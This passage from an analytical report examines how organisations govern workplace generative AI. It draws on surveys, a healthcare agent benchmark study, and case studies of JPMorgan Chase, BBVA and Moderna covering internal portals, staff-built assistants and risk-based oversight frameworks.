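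The third organisation, an eight-person consultancy, licensed ChatGPT, but some employees still occasionally used private accounts for sensitive topics because they wanted to keep that data separate. This precaution moved sensitive material outside the company's view. A clear rule would have helped these employees more than a ban or a warning.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, based on 18 interviews from March and April 2026, covers a wider range of sectors. It reports that regulated organisations inherit many of their rules, while others have to invent them. This makes imposed and emergent governance harder to compare. A bank and a software firm also differ in customers, data and legal duties, so if the bank has fewer accidents, its rules may not be the reason.

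Public bodies don't always write the rules first either. The head of digital platforms at one national ministry said that 94 per cent of the staff in his organisation used generative AI daily while it was still writing its policies. This is one manager's estimate, and the researchers chose senior people for the variety of their experience, so the figure is weak evidence about other ministries. But it does show that a policy can arrive after nearly everyone has formed a routine, in which case it has to change habits as well as set limits.

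The same researchers propose that the important factor is how well the controls on an AI system fit the authority an organisation gives it. Controls heavy enough to cause needless delay for a tool that only suggests wording might still be too weak for an agent that changes software by itself. The researchers call this the alignment hypothesis and leave it for others to test quantitatively.

### Do clear rules raise use?

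There is some evidence that clear rules encourage staff to use AI, although shadow AI suggests that they will use it whatever the policy is. Google's DORA programme, which surveys software professionals about how their teams work, has reported much higher adoption of AI in organisations with a clear policy on acceptable use. The proposed reason is plausible. A developer who doesn't know whether pasting code into a chatbot is a sacking offence may avoid the chatbot, and a policy that specifies which code is safe to paste removes the doubt.

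In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of employees who used AI said they had done so without knowing whether it was allowed, so uncertainty did not stop them. A policy would have its largest effect on more cautious colleagues, whom a survey of AI users leaves out.

The correlation could also exist because AI use leads companies to write policies. A company has little reason to write rules for AI until enough of its staff use it to make rules necessary. Or both could have a common cause. A large firm with a good budget might buy licences, run training and write a policy in the same month, and readers of a survey could then attribute to the policy an increase in use that the licences caused.

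Another possibility is that a policy changes what people admit. For example, 60 per cent of developers might use AI at each of two firms. In the firm without a policy, half of those developers keep quiet about it, so a survey finds 30 per cent. In the firm with a policy, nearly all of them feel safe enough to answer honestly, so the survey finds close to 60 per cent. Adoption would look almost twice as high in the firm with a policy, even though actual use is the same.

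A company could test this fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign some teams to get a policy in January and the rest in June, then compare the teams' software logs and questionnaire answers. If AI use rose in the first group in January and in the second only in June, the policy would be the likely cause. The test would still measure only adoption, not accidents. If a clear policy led more people to use AI, accidents per person could fall while the total rose.

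### Written rules for AI agents

Some rules are written for AI agents, such as those in the AGENTS.md files of open-source projects. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested whether such rules improve an agent's work. They built a governance framework from 321 sources, condensed part of it into a procedure of about 5,200 characters, and placed this procedure at the start of each task. They compared the same model's results with and without it.

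The tasks came from CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare cases. An agent handles each case with software tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and passes only if the records it leaves satisfy every required check. A third of the cases involve *prior authorisation*, in which a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The procedure helped some models with these cases but did not help other models.

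| Model | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code (Moonshot) | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 20% | 16% |
| Kimi 2.6 (Moonshot) | 24% | 16% |

The procedure sometimes made results much worse on other kinds of case. Gemini's average score fell by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had to decide, as the insurer, whether a treatment was justified. GPT-5.6-sol passed only two of 24 cases about organising patients' continuing care, down from six.

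Johnson and Naimi think a long procedure helps only when a model has capacity left over from the task. On a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the full procedure reduced passes from two in 20 to one, while a one-sentence instruction to re-read every change and confirm that it had saved raised them to four. The instruction addressed the most common failure among the open models, which was to take an action and never check that it had worked. The researchers' statistical test confirms that a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

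The best results came from rules tailored to each case. For each task, Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished case should contain, drawn from the case's policy and published standards but not from the answer key. With these descriptions, Opus 4.8 passed 68 per cent of the prior-authorisation cases at the first attempt, compared with 40 per cent under the general procedure.

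The experiment compares long rules with short ones, and general rules with specific ones. It does not compare imposed rules with rules that grow out of use, because all of these rules were in place before the agent began. The one-sentence check resembles a rule people add after watching something fail, and the gains from case-specific instructions fit Hayek's point about the value of local knowledge. But an overseer who studied the work closely enough could have written both in advance.

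The evidence is also thin. Most comparisons used 25 cases or fewer and ran each case once. For Opus 4.8, the 24 per cent figure has an uncertainty range of 12 to 43 and the 40 per cent figure has a range of 23 to 59, so they overlap heavily. The general procedure fully covered only eight of the framework's 26 components and left out human approval, which many companies would consider the most important control. Johnson and Naimi tested their own framework, and they call the findings exploratory. They also measured whether agents finished their tasks, and an agent could finish more tasks but still occasionally do something dangerous.

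### What nobody has measured

No study seems to compare how often AI tools cause harm in similar firms, some with rules imposed beforehand and others with rules that grew out of use. Surveys of rule-breaking are a poor substitute, because an employee can break a rule without harming anyone, for instance by pasting a published press release into a banned chatbot, or do a good deal of damage by following an outdated policy. Gillespie and colleagues come a little closer to measuring harm. They found that 56 per cent of employees who use AI had made mistakes at work because of it, but those mistakes could be anything from a misspelt name to a payment to the wrong account.

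Ostrom's work would suggest that employees follow AI rules more faithfully when they helped to write them than when a compliance department did, but nobody seems to have tested this. These surveys also don't cover harm to customers, job applicants or other outsiders.

Companies often lack the records for such research. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. They found that many organisations provide AI tools, but fewer provide training or clear policies. They also found that most teams do not use objective measures of productivity or quality. Without such measures, a firm cannot tell whether a new rule has reduced errors.

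A large employer with many similar offices could compare the two approaches fairly by assigning offices to them at random. Half would get a full set of written rules and need approval before using AI tools. The other half would start with a few rules about data, and staff would write the rest at monthly meetings. Outside auditors would check a sample of work from both groups, since incident reports alone would be misleading.

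Serious harm is rare, which makes the two approaches hard to compare. If one task in 1,000 went badly wrong under one approach and one in 2,000 under the other, the auditors would have to check about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That might be feasible for errors in invoices, which software can help to check. But auditors may not be able to see leaks like Samsung's in the finished work, so detailed accounts of individual companies are likely to remain the main evidence on such leaks for some time.

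## Two banks: JPMorgan Chase and BBVA

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, and BBVA, a Spanish bank with about 120,000 employees, have both given most of their staff access to generative AI. JPMorgan blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, built its own portal and released it in mid-2024. BBVA bought ChatGPT Enterprise in spring 2024 and let employees build thousands of custom assistants with it.

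### JPMorgan's block and the portal that followed

JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, a few weeks before Samsung's leaks. *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (Estrada, 2023) reported that the restriction was part of the bank's standard controls on outside software and was not prompted by any particular event. It was therefore a clearer example of rules imposed beforehand than Samsung's ban.

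*JPMorganChase* (Bojinov, Lakhani and Lane, 2025), a Harvard Business School case study, relies on interviews with the bank's executives. The bank approved the text before publication, so the study probably leaves out the worst moments. Ashley Bacon, the chief risk officer, recalls finding ChatGPT "instantly amazing" and urging fellow executives to try it on their personal devices. But he also worried that staff would paste confidential information into it, so the bank blocked ChatGPT and started work on an internal version.

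In March 2023 JPMorgan signed a contract with Microsoft that let it run client data through OpenAI's models behind its own security controls. Teams began experimenting, and within weeks a central intake portal had collected 1,000 ideas. The bank then built LLM Suite, a portal that let ordinary staff use language models. A handful of people tested it in January 2024, 100 in April and 1,000 in May, when the bank approved it for general release. The number of users doubled in five days.

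By November 2024 LLM Suite had 200,000 users, about two-thirds of the workforce. JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) dates the release to that summer, says the portal reached this number within eight months, and attributes the growth partly to demand from employees. Use seems to have been voluntary. According to Bojinov and colleagues, about 30 per cent of people with access were active at first and about half once the portal had spread widely, which is about a third of the workforce and still a lot of people for a new tool.

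### What the portal controls and what staff decide

LLM Suite looks much like ChatGPT, but JPMorgan Chase controls the models and data behind it. American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* explains that the bank tests each new model before adding it. Before connecting a data source, the bank determines who is responsible for the data and whether they duplicate or contradict another source. Outside companies may not train their models on the bank's data, including what employees type. The portal also logs every prompt and answer so that compliance staff can review them later.

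JPMorgan approves the models and the data and keeps records, but it mostly lets employees decide what to use the portal for. They also have some choice among the approved models. A lawyer can use the portal to analyse a contract, and a banker can use it to draft a client presentation, without getting the task approved. This partly solves the problem that Schneider and colleagues raised, that nobody can list a chatbot's uses in advance.

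The bank is stricter when a team wants to build a new application. The team must register the application, and the review depends on its risk. An independent group validates high-risk applications, including all customer-facing ones. For a low-risk internal tool, the sponsor and the bank's control staff assess the risks together and usually require a person to check the output. The compliance and operational risk department reviews all of these assessments.

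Most chatbot suppliers charge for each user, so managers ask whether each employee is worth the fee. JPMorgan pays only for the computing power that people use on its portal, so it could cheaply give accounts to staff who might hardly use them. But the bill grows with use. In July 2026 the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said staff should not use the most expensive model to summarise an analyst's report, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). Barnum called the cost "trivial" for the first half of the year but expected it to rise. Although this advice came from headquarters, it is emergent governance because it grew out of two years of use.

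The bank has gone back to blocking first, as it did in 2023, but this time the rule covers customers' tools rather than employees'. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the bank barred outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, citing security risks.

### Lessons from a pilot

The best-documented rules that grew out of use at JPMorgan come from its private bank, which typically serves clients with at least $10 million. In 2023 a team there built PlanningGPT, an estate-planning chatbot for advisers, 600 of whom asked it 4,300 questions. Specialists then checked 3,700 of the answers, choosing some because they looked riskier than average and others at random.

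They judged half of the answers correct and complete, and another 40 per cent correct but only partly complete. For an improved version that could also use public information, those shares were 90 per cent and 6 per cent.

The pilot set the pattern for later tools by producing standards for how specialists should review answers, a way to feed corrections back, and software for removing expired documents. Later teams extended the checks to every question from pilot users. They found that badly wrong answers often came from outdated source documents, which led marketing and other departments to supply better ones. Although the platform was centrally run, the specialists stayed responsible for the content because they knew it best, in line with Hayek's argument.

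Other teams copied the idea and built separate chatbots for tax, philanthropy, investments and the bank's daily view of the markets. Advisers lost track of which one to ask. In summer 2024 the private bank put them all behind a single assistant called Coach, which it launched to 3,000 advisers that October. A careful compliance department might have anticipated the expired documents, but it would have been much harder to foresee that several good chatbots could be less useful than one.

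### BBVA's review and its first accounts

BBVA says it also completed its legal checks before signing with OpenAI, taking two months over the risk assessment, legal review and checks under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This was far quicker than the 15 months between JPMorgan's block and the approval of LLM Suite, but JPMorgan had to build its portal, while BBVA bought a finished product that had not existed when JPMorgan started.

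In May 2024 BBVA announced that it was giving out 3,000 ChatGPT Enterprise licences, though later reports put the number at 3,300. Everyone who got a licence had to take training. The bank said it would collect suggestions from users in several countries and pass on the practices that worked.

A small central team in Madrid could not do this alone, so it relied on a network of "champions" in the bank's countries and business areas. The team gave each champion a set of licences and let them choose who received them. Elena Alfaro, who runs AI adoption at BBVA, says in OpenAI's recorded webinar *How AI is changing the future of banking* that her team advised the champions to pick people who were already keen on the technology and willing to help others.

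The most advanced users became "wizards". OpenAI describes champions and wizards running practical workshops, helping colleagues fit ChatGPT into their daily work, and watching for problems and valuable uses. The network gave BBVA a way to share what one team learned with another, which some organisations in earlier studies lacked.

BBVA widened access as demand grew. It had 11,000 licences by May 2025 and announced that December that all 120,000 employees in 25 countries would get one. By June 2026 about 100,000 were using ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI (2026).

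### Twenty thousand assistants

Employees built nearly 3,000 custom assistants in the first five months, about one for each licence. Many do one narrow job. Nine lawyers at BBVA receive some 40,000 questions a year from branch managers on behalf of clients, roughly 20 per lawyer each working day. An assistant now drafts the answers from the legal team's own documents. Another assistant, Emilia, contains the bank's guidelines on writing to customers, which employees previously had to remember, and applies them by suggesting clearer wording for web pages and letters.

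BBVA keeps a shared library, the GPT Store, for assistants that may interest the whole bank. According to BBVA, it held 700 in late 2024 and 1,000 by May 2025. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) reports that employees had created more than 20,000 assistants by November 2025, of which about 4,000 were in frequent use.

It isn't necessarily bad that only one in five assistants stays in use. An assistant takes little effort to build, and somebody may need it for only one project. But the other 16,000 still contain instructions and documents, and a colleague who finds one next year may not know that its documents are out of date. JPMorgan found that outdated documents were behind many of Coach's mistakes. BBVA says it regularly evaluates the quality of its assistants, but specialists probably couldn't give 20,000 of them the attention that JPMorgan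 gave to PlanningGPT.

OpenAI was still giving the same two figures in June 2026, when about nine times as many employees had accounts. Either the newer users built very few assistants or nobody had updated the count. OpenAI's retirement of custom GPTs may force a clear-out anyway, since someone will have to decide which ones are worth rebuilding.

Whatever employees build, AI may not write directly to BBVA's central databases unless a person has validated the entry. If an assistant suggests a wrong change to a customer's record, the change is saved only if an employee accepts it. The bank also keeps an inventory of its AI systems and monitors them for errors, according to BBVA's *Responsible innovation*.

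Agents make such limits harder to maintain because people use them to make changes as well as suggest them. In October 2026 BBVA announced plans to work with the chip company NVIDIA to explore safety and governance software for agents. BBVA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November, after more than a year of developing agents, the bank was moving to a new model for expanding their use with "robust governance and controls".

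### Which rules came first

Both banks set rules about data and access before most employees had an account, and learned about content and training afterwards.

| Bank | Rule or practice | When it came | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Block on ChatGPT | Before use of the bank's own tools | Risk managers |
| JPMorgan | Registration of new applications, with review according to risk | Before each application goes live | Risk and compliance departments |
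| JPMorgan | Approved models and data, with logs of every prompt | Before general release | Central data and technology teams |
| JPMorgan | Specialist checks on answers, removal of expired documents | From the PlanningGPT pilot | Private bank's specialists and technologists |
| JPMorgan | Cheaper models for simple tasks | From use, as costs rose | Senior management |
| BBVA | Risk, legal and privacy review | Before use | Legal, compliance and security departments |
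| BBVA | Training with every account | Before use | Central adoption team |
| BBVA | Human validation before AI writes to central databases | Unclear, probably before use | The bank's central governance |
| BBVA | Special training for senior leaders | From use, after some leaders made little progress | Central adoption team |
| BBVA | Shared library of useful assistants | From use | Employees built the assistants and the bank ran the library |

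JPMorgan's central staff wrote most of its early rules, but a single division worked out how to check answers. BBVA's employees had more freedom to build, while the Madrid team set up the training and the library. Neither bank let employees decide where confidential data could go.

### Rules from outside the bank

Both banks must follow some rules whether or not their executives agree with them. Privacy law limits what either may do with European customers' data. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for credit scoring will apply to JPMorgan's European business as well as to BBVA.

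One of BBVA's best-known assistants, Credit Analysis Pro, collects facts about companies from annual reports and news coverage. It seems to fall outside the high-risk class because it deals with companies rather than people. But if an employee adapted it to score applicants for personal loans, Article 25 could make the bank its provider.

American regulators have long published guidance on *model risk*, the risk that a bank loses money because it relied on a faulty or misused model. The 2011 version was in force when JPMorgan released LLM Suite. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new guidance recommends that objective experts challenge a model and that banks generally validate it before first use and keep monitoring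 it afterwards. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation if it limits the use or watches the results more closely.

JPMorgan's independent review of high-risk applications follows much the same pattern, but the new guidance does not require it. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers neither LLM Suite's chatbots nor BBVA's assistants. It sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, and they expect each bank to work out suitable controls for the tools the footnote excludes.

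The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also addressed the guidance to federally licensed branches of foreign banks. The guidance could apply to BBVA only through such a branch. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents. Meanwhile, bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

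This lets the regulators wait until they know more, and Collingridge's argument covers both the reason for waiting and the danger of it. The regulators' approach also explains how two closely supervised banks could take such different routes, since outside rules covered a good deal about protecting data and customers but very little about how to run a chatbot.

### Trust, mandates and the figures for success

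*The Hidden Demand for AI Inside Your Company*, a Harvard Business Review article by Alfaro, Cabrales and colleagues (2026), helped make BBVA's programme a well-known example of staff-led adoption. Its subtitle credits the bank with "ditching centralized mandates and following employees' lead". BBVA sums up the conclusion as saying that success comes from trusting the innovators a company already has rather than imposing technology guidelines from the top.

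BBVA presented the article as recognition by Harvard Business Review, but Alfaro runs the programme it praises, and her co-authors came from BBVA and four universities. The article may still be accurate, and insiders know things that outsiders cannot see, but they also have reason to remember the workshops more favourably than the legal review.

The claim holds up well on one point, the origin of the tools. People who did the work thought of and built Emilia and the assistant for branch managers' legal questions, without a central office deciding that the bank needed them. Alfaro's team then helped the good tools spread. A committee in Madrid would surely have missed many of them.

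Management directed much of the rest of the programme. The bank completed legal and security reviews before opening the first account, chose the supplier, and required everyone to take training. It demanded more of senior leaders. Alfaro says in the webinar that her team monitored how they used ChatGPT, found that some were not doing very well, and designed sessions that were "kind of mandatory". More than 200 leaders attended, including the chief executive, and the team checked afterwards that their use had gone up.

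BBVA also says the small number of licences at the start created demand, a cause that has little to do with trust. People may want something more because a colleague has it and they do not.

JPMorgan also mixed freedom and pressure. In June 2023 its asset and wealth management division, which includes the private bank, held an "AI Day" and told senior managers to bring ideas and that taking part would count in their performance reviews. The division also published figures on which groups used the tools most. Yet the division's chief executive, Mary Erdoes, credits a "bottom-up approach" for its progress, in terms very close to BBVA's. Both banks also ran contests for employees' ideas. If JPMorgan, with its own portal, and BBVA, with bought accounts, both reached most of their staff, trust in employees may have mattered less than a good tool, easy access and managers who plainly wanted people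 to use it.

The figures for BBVA's success are also less reliable than they look. The share of active users stays close to 83 per cent for more than a year, but the period it refers to keeps changing. BBVA published the first two figures in the table and OpenAI published the rest, including one in OpenAI (2025).

| Date | Employees with accounts | Share active | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | About 3,000 | 83% | Weekly |
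| May 2025 | 3,300, rising to 11,000 | 83% | At least once a day |
| November 2025 | 11,000 | 83% | Weekly |
| December 2025 | 11,000 | More than 80% | Daily |
| June 2026 | About 100,000 | More than 70% | Monthly in one place, weekly in another |

If 830 of 1,000 people open ChatGPT once a week, they make 830 visits a week, but if they open it every working day, they make at least 4,150. The daily and weekly figures could both be right only if almost everyone who used it in a given week used it every day. More likely, somebody copied the number and changed the period by mistake. The fall to 70 per cent makes sense, because the first accounts went to enthusiasts and the later ones to everybody else. BBVA now puts weekly use at just over half across all its generative AI tools and all its employees.

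The figures for time saved are mostly employees' own estimates. In May 2025, users who automated tasks with ChatGPT reported saving 2.8 hours a week. OpenAI rounded this to about three hours per employee and still applied that figure in June 2026 to a far larger and less enthusiastic group. BBVA separately says that AI saves its account managers three to four hours of administrative work a week (Arufe, 2026, *BBVA reivindica la IA como “una gran oportunidad”*). JPMorgan estimates that LLM Suite saves one or two hours.

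People are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help, and someone who wants to keep a licence has a reason to overestimate the time saved. If 100,000 employees each saved three hours a week, the total would equal the work of about 8,000 full-time staff, enough to show up in staffing or output if the savings were real. Tests of single tasks are better evidence. In Peru, BBVA timed an assistant that more than 3,000 employees use and found that it cut the time to handle a query from about seven and a half minutes to one. Alfaro says her team has measured savings of 70 to 90 per cent in many processes.

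These figures measure use and time but not mistakes, and a one-minute query doesn't help if the answer is wrong. JPMorgan's check of 3,700 answers about estate planning, done before most advisers had the tool, is the closest either bank has come to a public count of mistakes. BBVA could likewise have its specialists check a few thousand answers from the 4,000 assistants that employees use most.

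## Moderna: staff-built assistants and the rules that followed

Moderna, the American biotechnology company, let its staff build custom assistants as freely as BBVA did, and within a year some of the assistants worried its executives. The Harvard Business School case study *Moderna* (Bojinov, Lakhani and colleagues, 2025) follows the company from a hurriedly built chatbot in May 2023 to a meeting in late December 2024, where four executives discussed whether head office should take over the assistants.

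Moderna approved the case study before publication. It had also paid Lakhani as a "key opinion leader", an outside expert who advises a drug company, although Harvard paid for the study. Most of the quotations come from executives who ran the programme. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme worked, but better evidence of what went wrong, because a company has little reason to approve embarrassing details that aren't true.

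### A block with a replacement

By spring 2023 many Moderna employees were using the public version of ChatGPT at work. Adrian Masson, who helped lead the company's AI programme, recalls that they were solving "real business needs" with it and that Moderna did not want to take that away. But the company also had to protect its drug research and the medical records of its trial volunteers, and it could not have undone a leak of either.

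In May 2023 Moderna's chief information officer, Brad Miller, told staff by email that they would lose access to public ChatGPT and would use mChat instead. This in-house chatbot ran on OpenAI's models through a connection that kept what staff typed out of OpenAI's training data. A small engineering team built it in two weeks. Brice Challamel, the vice-president in charge of AI products, said on the podcast AI First that the work took about 12 weeks, apparently counting the security and privacy checks as well.

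Even 12 weeks was quick compared with other companies. After their employers' bans, staff in Samsung's device division waited about seven months for an in-house chatbot, and JPMorgan's staff waited more than a year. Moderna's staff could switch to mChat as soon as they lost ChatGPT. Moderna reported that nearly 65 per cent of employees were active users of mChat by October 2023, and Bojinov and colleagues put the share at about 75 per cent by the end of the year. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many kept using ChatGPT on their own phones.

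The block is the only outright prohibition in this account. It grew partly out of use, since Moderna's leaders wrote it in response to what staff were doing, but they did not wait for a leak before imposing it.

### Finding out what the tool was for

Moderna gave mChat to all its employees without knowing what they would do with it. Within a month, Challamel and Masson invited them to enter their best prompts in a contest. More than 180 entries came in, and colleagues voted by reacting to them in the company's messaging app. The top prize was a trip to California to meet OpenAI's founders.

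Challamel concedes that this was a popularity contest. He wanted to find people others would follow, and chose winners from every part of the company so that each part would have somebody to promote the tool. Votes are weak evidence that a prompt produces correct answers, and a funny prompt may beat a reliable one. The AI team learned more by running the entries through mChat and sorting them. It found that employees were using the tool as an assistant, a coach, a creative partner and a search tool.

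mChat had no internet connection, so people who asked it to find journal articles were often disappointed. Challamel feared that they would give up on the technology. Moderna responded with training instead of a rule, running sessions for staff and giving its top leaders an hour of instruction a week for eight weeks.

The company was more careful when mistakes could do more harm. In autumn 2023 the human resources department asked for an assistant to answer questions about health insurance and other benefits. Employees have only a short period each year to choose these, and may be unable to correct a mistake until the next period. The department worried about accuracy and whether staff would trust the answers.

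Three teams tested the assistant together on more than 700 cases before launch. They found inaccurate information in 4 per cent of the responses, or roughly 28, and traced nearly all of these to errors in the department's own documents that they had given it. JPMorgan's specialists had the same problem with outdated documents.

Employees then used the assistant more than 1,000 times during the enrolment period, and help-desk staff used it more than 800 times to answer colleagues' questions. At the error rate found in testing, 1,800 answers would include about 70 wrong ones. The true number was presumably lower if somebody corrected the documents first. The help desk's error rate without the assistant would be a useful comparison, since people who read a faulty document also repeat its errors.

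### Fourteen hundred assistants

In January 2024 Moderna began moving its staff to ChatGPT Enterprise. Only four engineers supported mChat, and they could not keep up with OpenAI's much larger team. Challamel explained in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Ensuring Responsible and Ethical Use of AI Technology* (2024) that employees had to study the company's AI policy and show that they understood it before they got access. Moderna therefore set its basic rules on conduct and data before most people opened an account.

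Moderna had far fewer rules about what employees could build. Employees in the company's AI training course had been asked to propose uses of AI in their own jobs, and by the end of 2023 they had sent the central digital team about 1,000 ideas. David Porter, who ran the course, thought that developing them all might take a decade. With custom assistants, employees could try many of these ideas themselves in an afternoon.

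The first 500 users built more than 700 assistants within two months, according to Kell (2024). By the end of the year the company had over 1,400, though one of its own lists put the number at about 2,000. The AI team had made only a small fraction of them. The chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, prompted some of this enthusiasm by asking about AI in every quarterly review with the heads of business units.

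Challamel built one of the best-known assistants himself. Red Ribbon Visuals creates backgrounds for video calls and slides in the company's colours, and he chose the subject because anyone could understand it. He said an assistant for standard operating procedures would have lost 90 per cent of the company right away.

The legal department built more serious assistants. Moderna's teams complete over 6,000 contracts a year and have only a few lawyers to ask about them, so one assistant answers employees' questions about contracts. Another covers company policies. Shannon Klinger, the chief legal officer, says compliance has improved because people now ask the assistant instead of waiting for a person. This is plausible, since many employees in surveys don't know their employer's rules, but she gives no figures.

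Most assistants had few users. In a company ranking from December 2024, the most popular had received 12,751 messages and the twentieth 342, so the remaining 1,380 or more had each received at most 342. CatGPT, which turns a photograph of a colleague into a portrait of a cat, ranked twelfth, and the finance assistant ranked fourteenth.

### What went wrong, and what might

Employees looking for help with travel expenses could choose from four assistants. "None of the four were made by the travel and expense team", Challamel said. The policies were complicated and changed often. If the company lowered its limit for hotel rooms, for example, the expense team would have had to find all four creators and ask them to update their documents. An employee who picked an assistant that hadn't been updated would get the old limit, with no warning that it was out of date.

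Hayek's argument for local knowledge applies poorly here. The four creators presumably knew what travellers found confusing, but the expense team knew the current rules, and nothing combined the two. JPMorgan's private bank also ended up with too many chatbots, but specialists there had at least built each one for their own subject.

Challamel also wondered how to maintain or remove outdated assistants, a problem that BBVA probably shares. Neglect is harder to notice in an assistant than in an old spreadsheet, because the assistant still answers as fluently as a new one.

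The most popular assistant, Self-Review GPT, guides employees through writing their self-assessments. According to The Information, Moderna's executives had it made after Challamel noticed on a dashboard that use of ChatGPT jumped every quarter at review time. The dashboard shows how often people use the chatbot and for what general subjects, but not their messages. Staff discovered this use, but head office decided to make it official.

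Tracey Franklin, who runs both human resources and technology, feared the assistant was partly replacing a process that helps employees develop. She asked whether some work should be off-limits to AI. Challamel told The Information he found it hard to imagine anyone sending a review to a manager without reading it. He may be too optimistic, since many employees in surveys elsewhere say they rely on AI output they haven't checked.

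Managers also used AI for reviews. Challamel described an executive who had recorded 17 evaluation meetings and used a purpose-built tool to sort the transcripts into the categories the company's software required. If both used AI, an employee and a manager could complete a review without either thinking very hard about it. Five of the 20 most popular assistants helped with some part of the year-end review, and together they received more than a third of the messages sent to those 20.

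DoseID was the assistant with the most serious possible consequences. Lee Quist, a physician and medical writer at Moderna, built it to help choose doses in clinical trials. A vaccine dose has to be high enough to produce an immune response but low enough to avoid bad reactions. Scientists normally analyse a large amount of trial data, write a report recommending a dose, and take it to a meeting for a final decision. DoseID does the analysis and drafts the report with them. Quist estimated that it would cut the time to a decision from a month to a couple of weeks.

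People still make that decision, as Challamel stresses. But they rely on the report, and if they had less time and read only DoseID's draft, they would be less likely to spot a study it had misread. The dose they choose may also be the one regulators eventually license. Bancel wondered whether such a tool needed regulatory approval.

Bancel also worried about sending regulators something an AI system had made up. This was a realistic possibility because another of the 20 most popular assistants, RegBot 3.0, helps Moderna answer regulators' questions. "If I decentralize, I'm assuming there are enough guardrails", he said, and he expected the quality and legal teams to supply them.

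### Grading the assistants

Moderna added its guardrails in stages. The leadership began with a published code of conduct based on the company's existing principles of integrity, quality and respect. The company then added a policy of dos and don'ts, which it planned to keep revising. By June 2024, Challamel was saying that employees could freely build assistants for themselves, that a manager had to approve any built for a team, and that the company would supervise any that became critical to the business. He expected a couple of dozen to become that important and said Moderna was "learning as we go".

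That scheme had no obvious place for Red Ribbon Visuals, which the whole company could use but nobody needed. In November 2024 Challamel's team replaced the scheme with a broader framework built around a matrix. The idea came from his experience of incident management, where staff responding to IT failures decide what to fix first by how bad a fault is and how many people it affects.

The matrix asks two questions about an assistant. One is how much damage a failure would do, on a scale from low to critical. The other is whether the audience is an individual, a team or the company. The answers put the assistant in one of three groups:

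- For the least critical assistants, creators mainly have to follow the code of conduct and the policy on AI use.
- For those in the middle, they must also meet higher standards of quality, maintenance and support.
- For the most critical, they must meet standards for design, monitoring, maintenance and documentation, under the strictest oversight.

The framework's checks on the more critical assistants include cybersecurity reviews and quarterly evaluations by oversight committees. Masson summed up the consequence for creators: "You're responsible for the way people are using your app." An employee who built a useful assistant for colleagues in an afternoon could therefore be responsible for maintaining it long afterward.

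Moderna drew up these risk tiers after staff had built hundreds of assistants, so its executives had real examples to sort. The framework grew out of use, although a central team wrote it and it binds later recruits like any imposed rule.

Bojinov and colleagues report the grades Moderna would give an image maker and the benefits assistant. The table's grade for DoseID is an inference from the two questions, not Moderna's own grade.

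| Assistant | What a failure could do | Audience | Group | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image maker for video calls | Produce an ugly background | Company | Least critical | Moderna |
| Benefits assistant | Mislead staff, or stop working, while they choose their insurance | Company | Most critical | Moderna |
| DoseID | Contribute to a wrong dose in a trial | Specialist team | Most critical | Inference |

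The image maker shows that a trivial tool can have many users without being critical. DoseID raises the opposite problem, because only a few specialists use it. If a small number of users could offset a severe failure, the matrix might put DoseID in the middle group, which would be a mistake. The matrix counts the people who use an assistant, but the people at risk from DoseID are trial volunteers and future patients, who never open it. Moderna would do better to count everyone who could be harmed.

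A handout from CTO Forum (2025) rates four example assistants by the severity of a failure and the size of the audience, and notes whether each one handles sensitive data. The note on data covers risks that the two ratings can miss. For example, one assistant that imitates a single employee's writing style has an audience of one, but it may contain confidential samples of that person's work.

The matrix also does little about Franklin's concern. It measures what happens if an assistant fails, but she worried that employees would stop reflecting on their own performance when Self-Review GPT worked well, which no quality check would catch. Someone has to decide whether the company wants employees to do that thinking themselves, and users who are glad to finish their reviews early may not be the best judges.

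The matrix probably helps more with the four expense assistants. It makes their creators responsible for maintenance and support, though it provides no way to choose among the assistants. Someone who built one as a favour to colleagues might happily hand it over to the expense team rather than take on those duties.

### Who should own the assistants

At the December meeting, a month after the framework, the executives were already asking whether it was enough. Miller said the approach had been to "let a thousand flowers bloom", and that it might need to change now that Moderna had about a thousand assistants. Challamel asked whether the company should take central ownership of the assistants to make sure that people built and used them properly. The executives also had to consider whether to tell regulators that the assistants had become part of Moderna's core processes. The case study leaves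 these questions open for students to debate.

Central ownership would give employees one expense assistant instead of four, and someone would be responsible for updating it even after its creator changed jobs. It would also improve record-keeping, since a physician who builds a tool to speed up the work is not necessarily good at documenting it. If a regulator asked how Moderna had arrived at a dose, the company could produce proper records of which version of DoseID the scientists had used and who had tested it.

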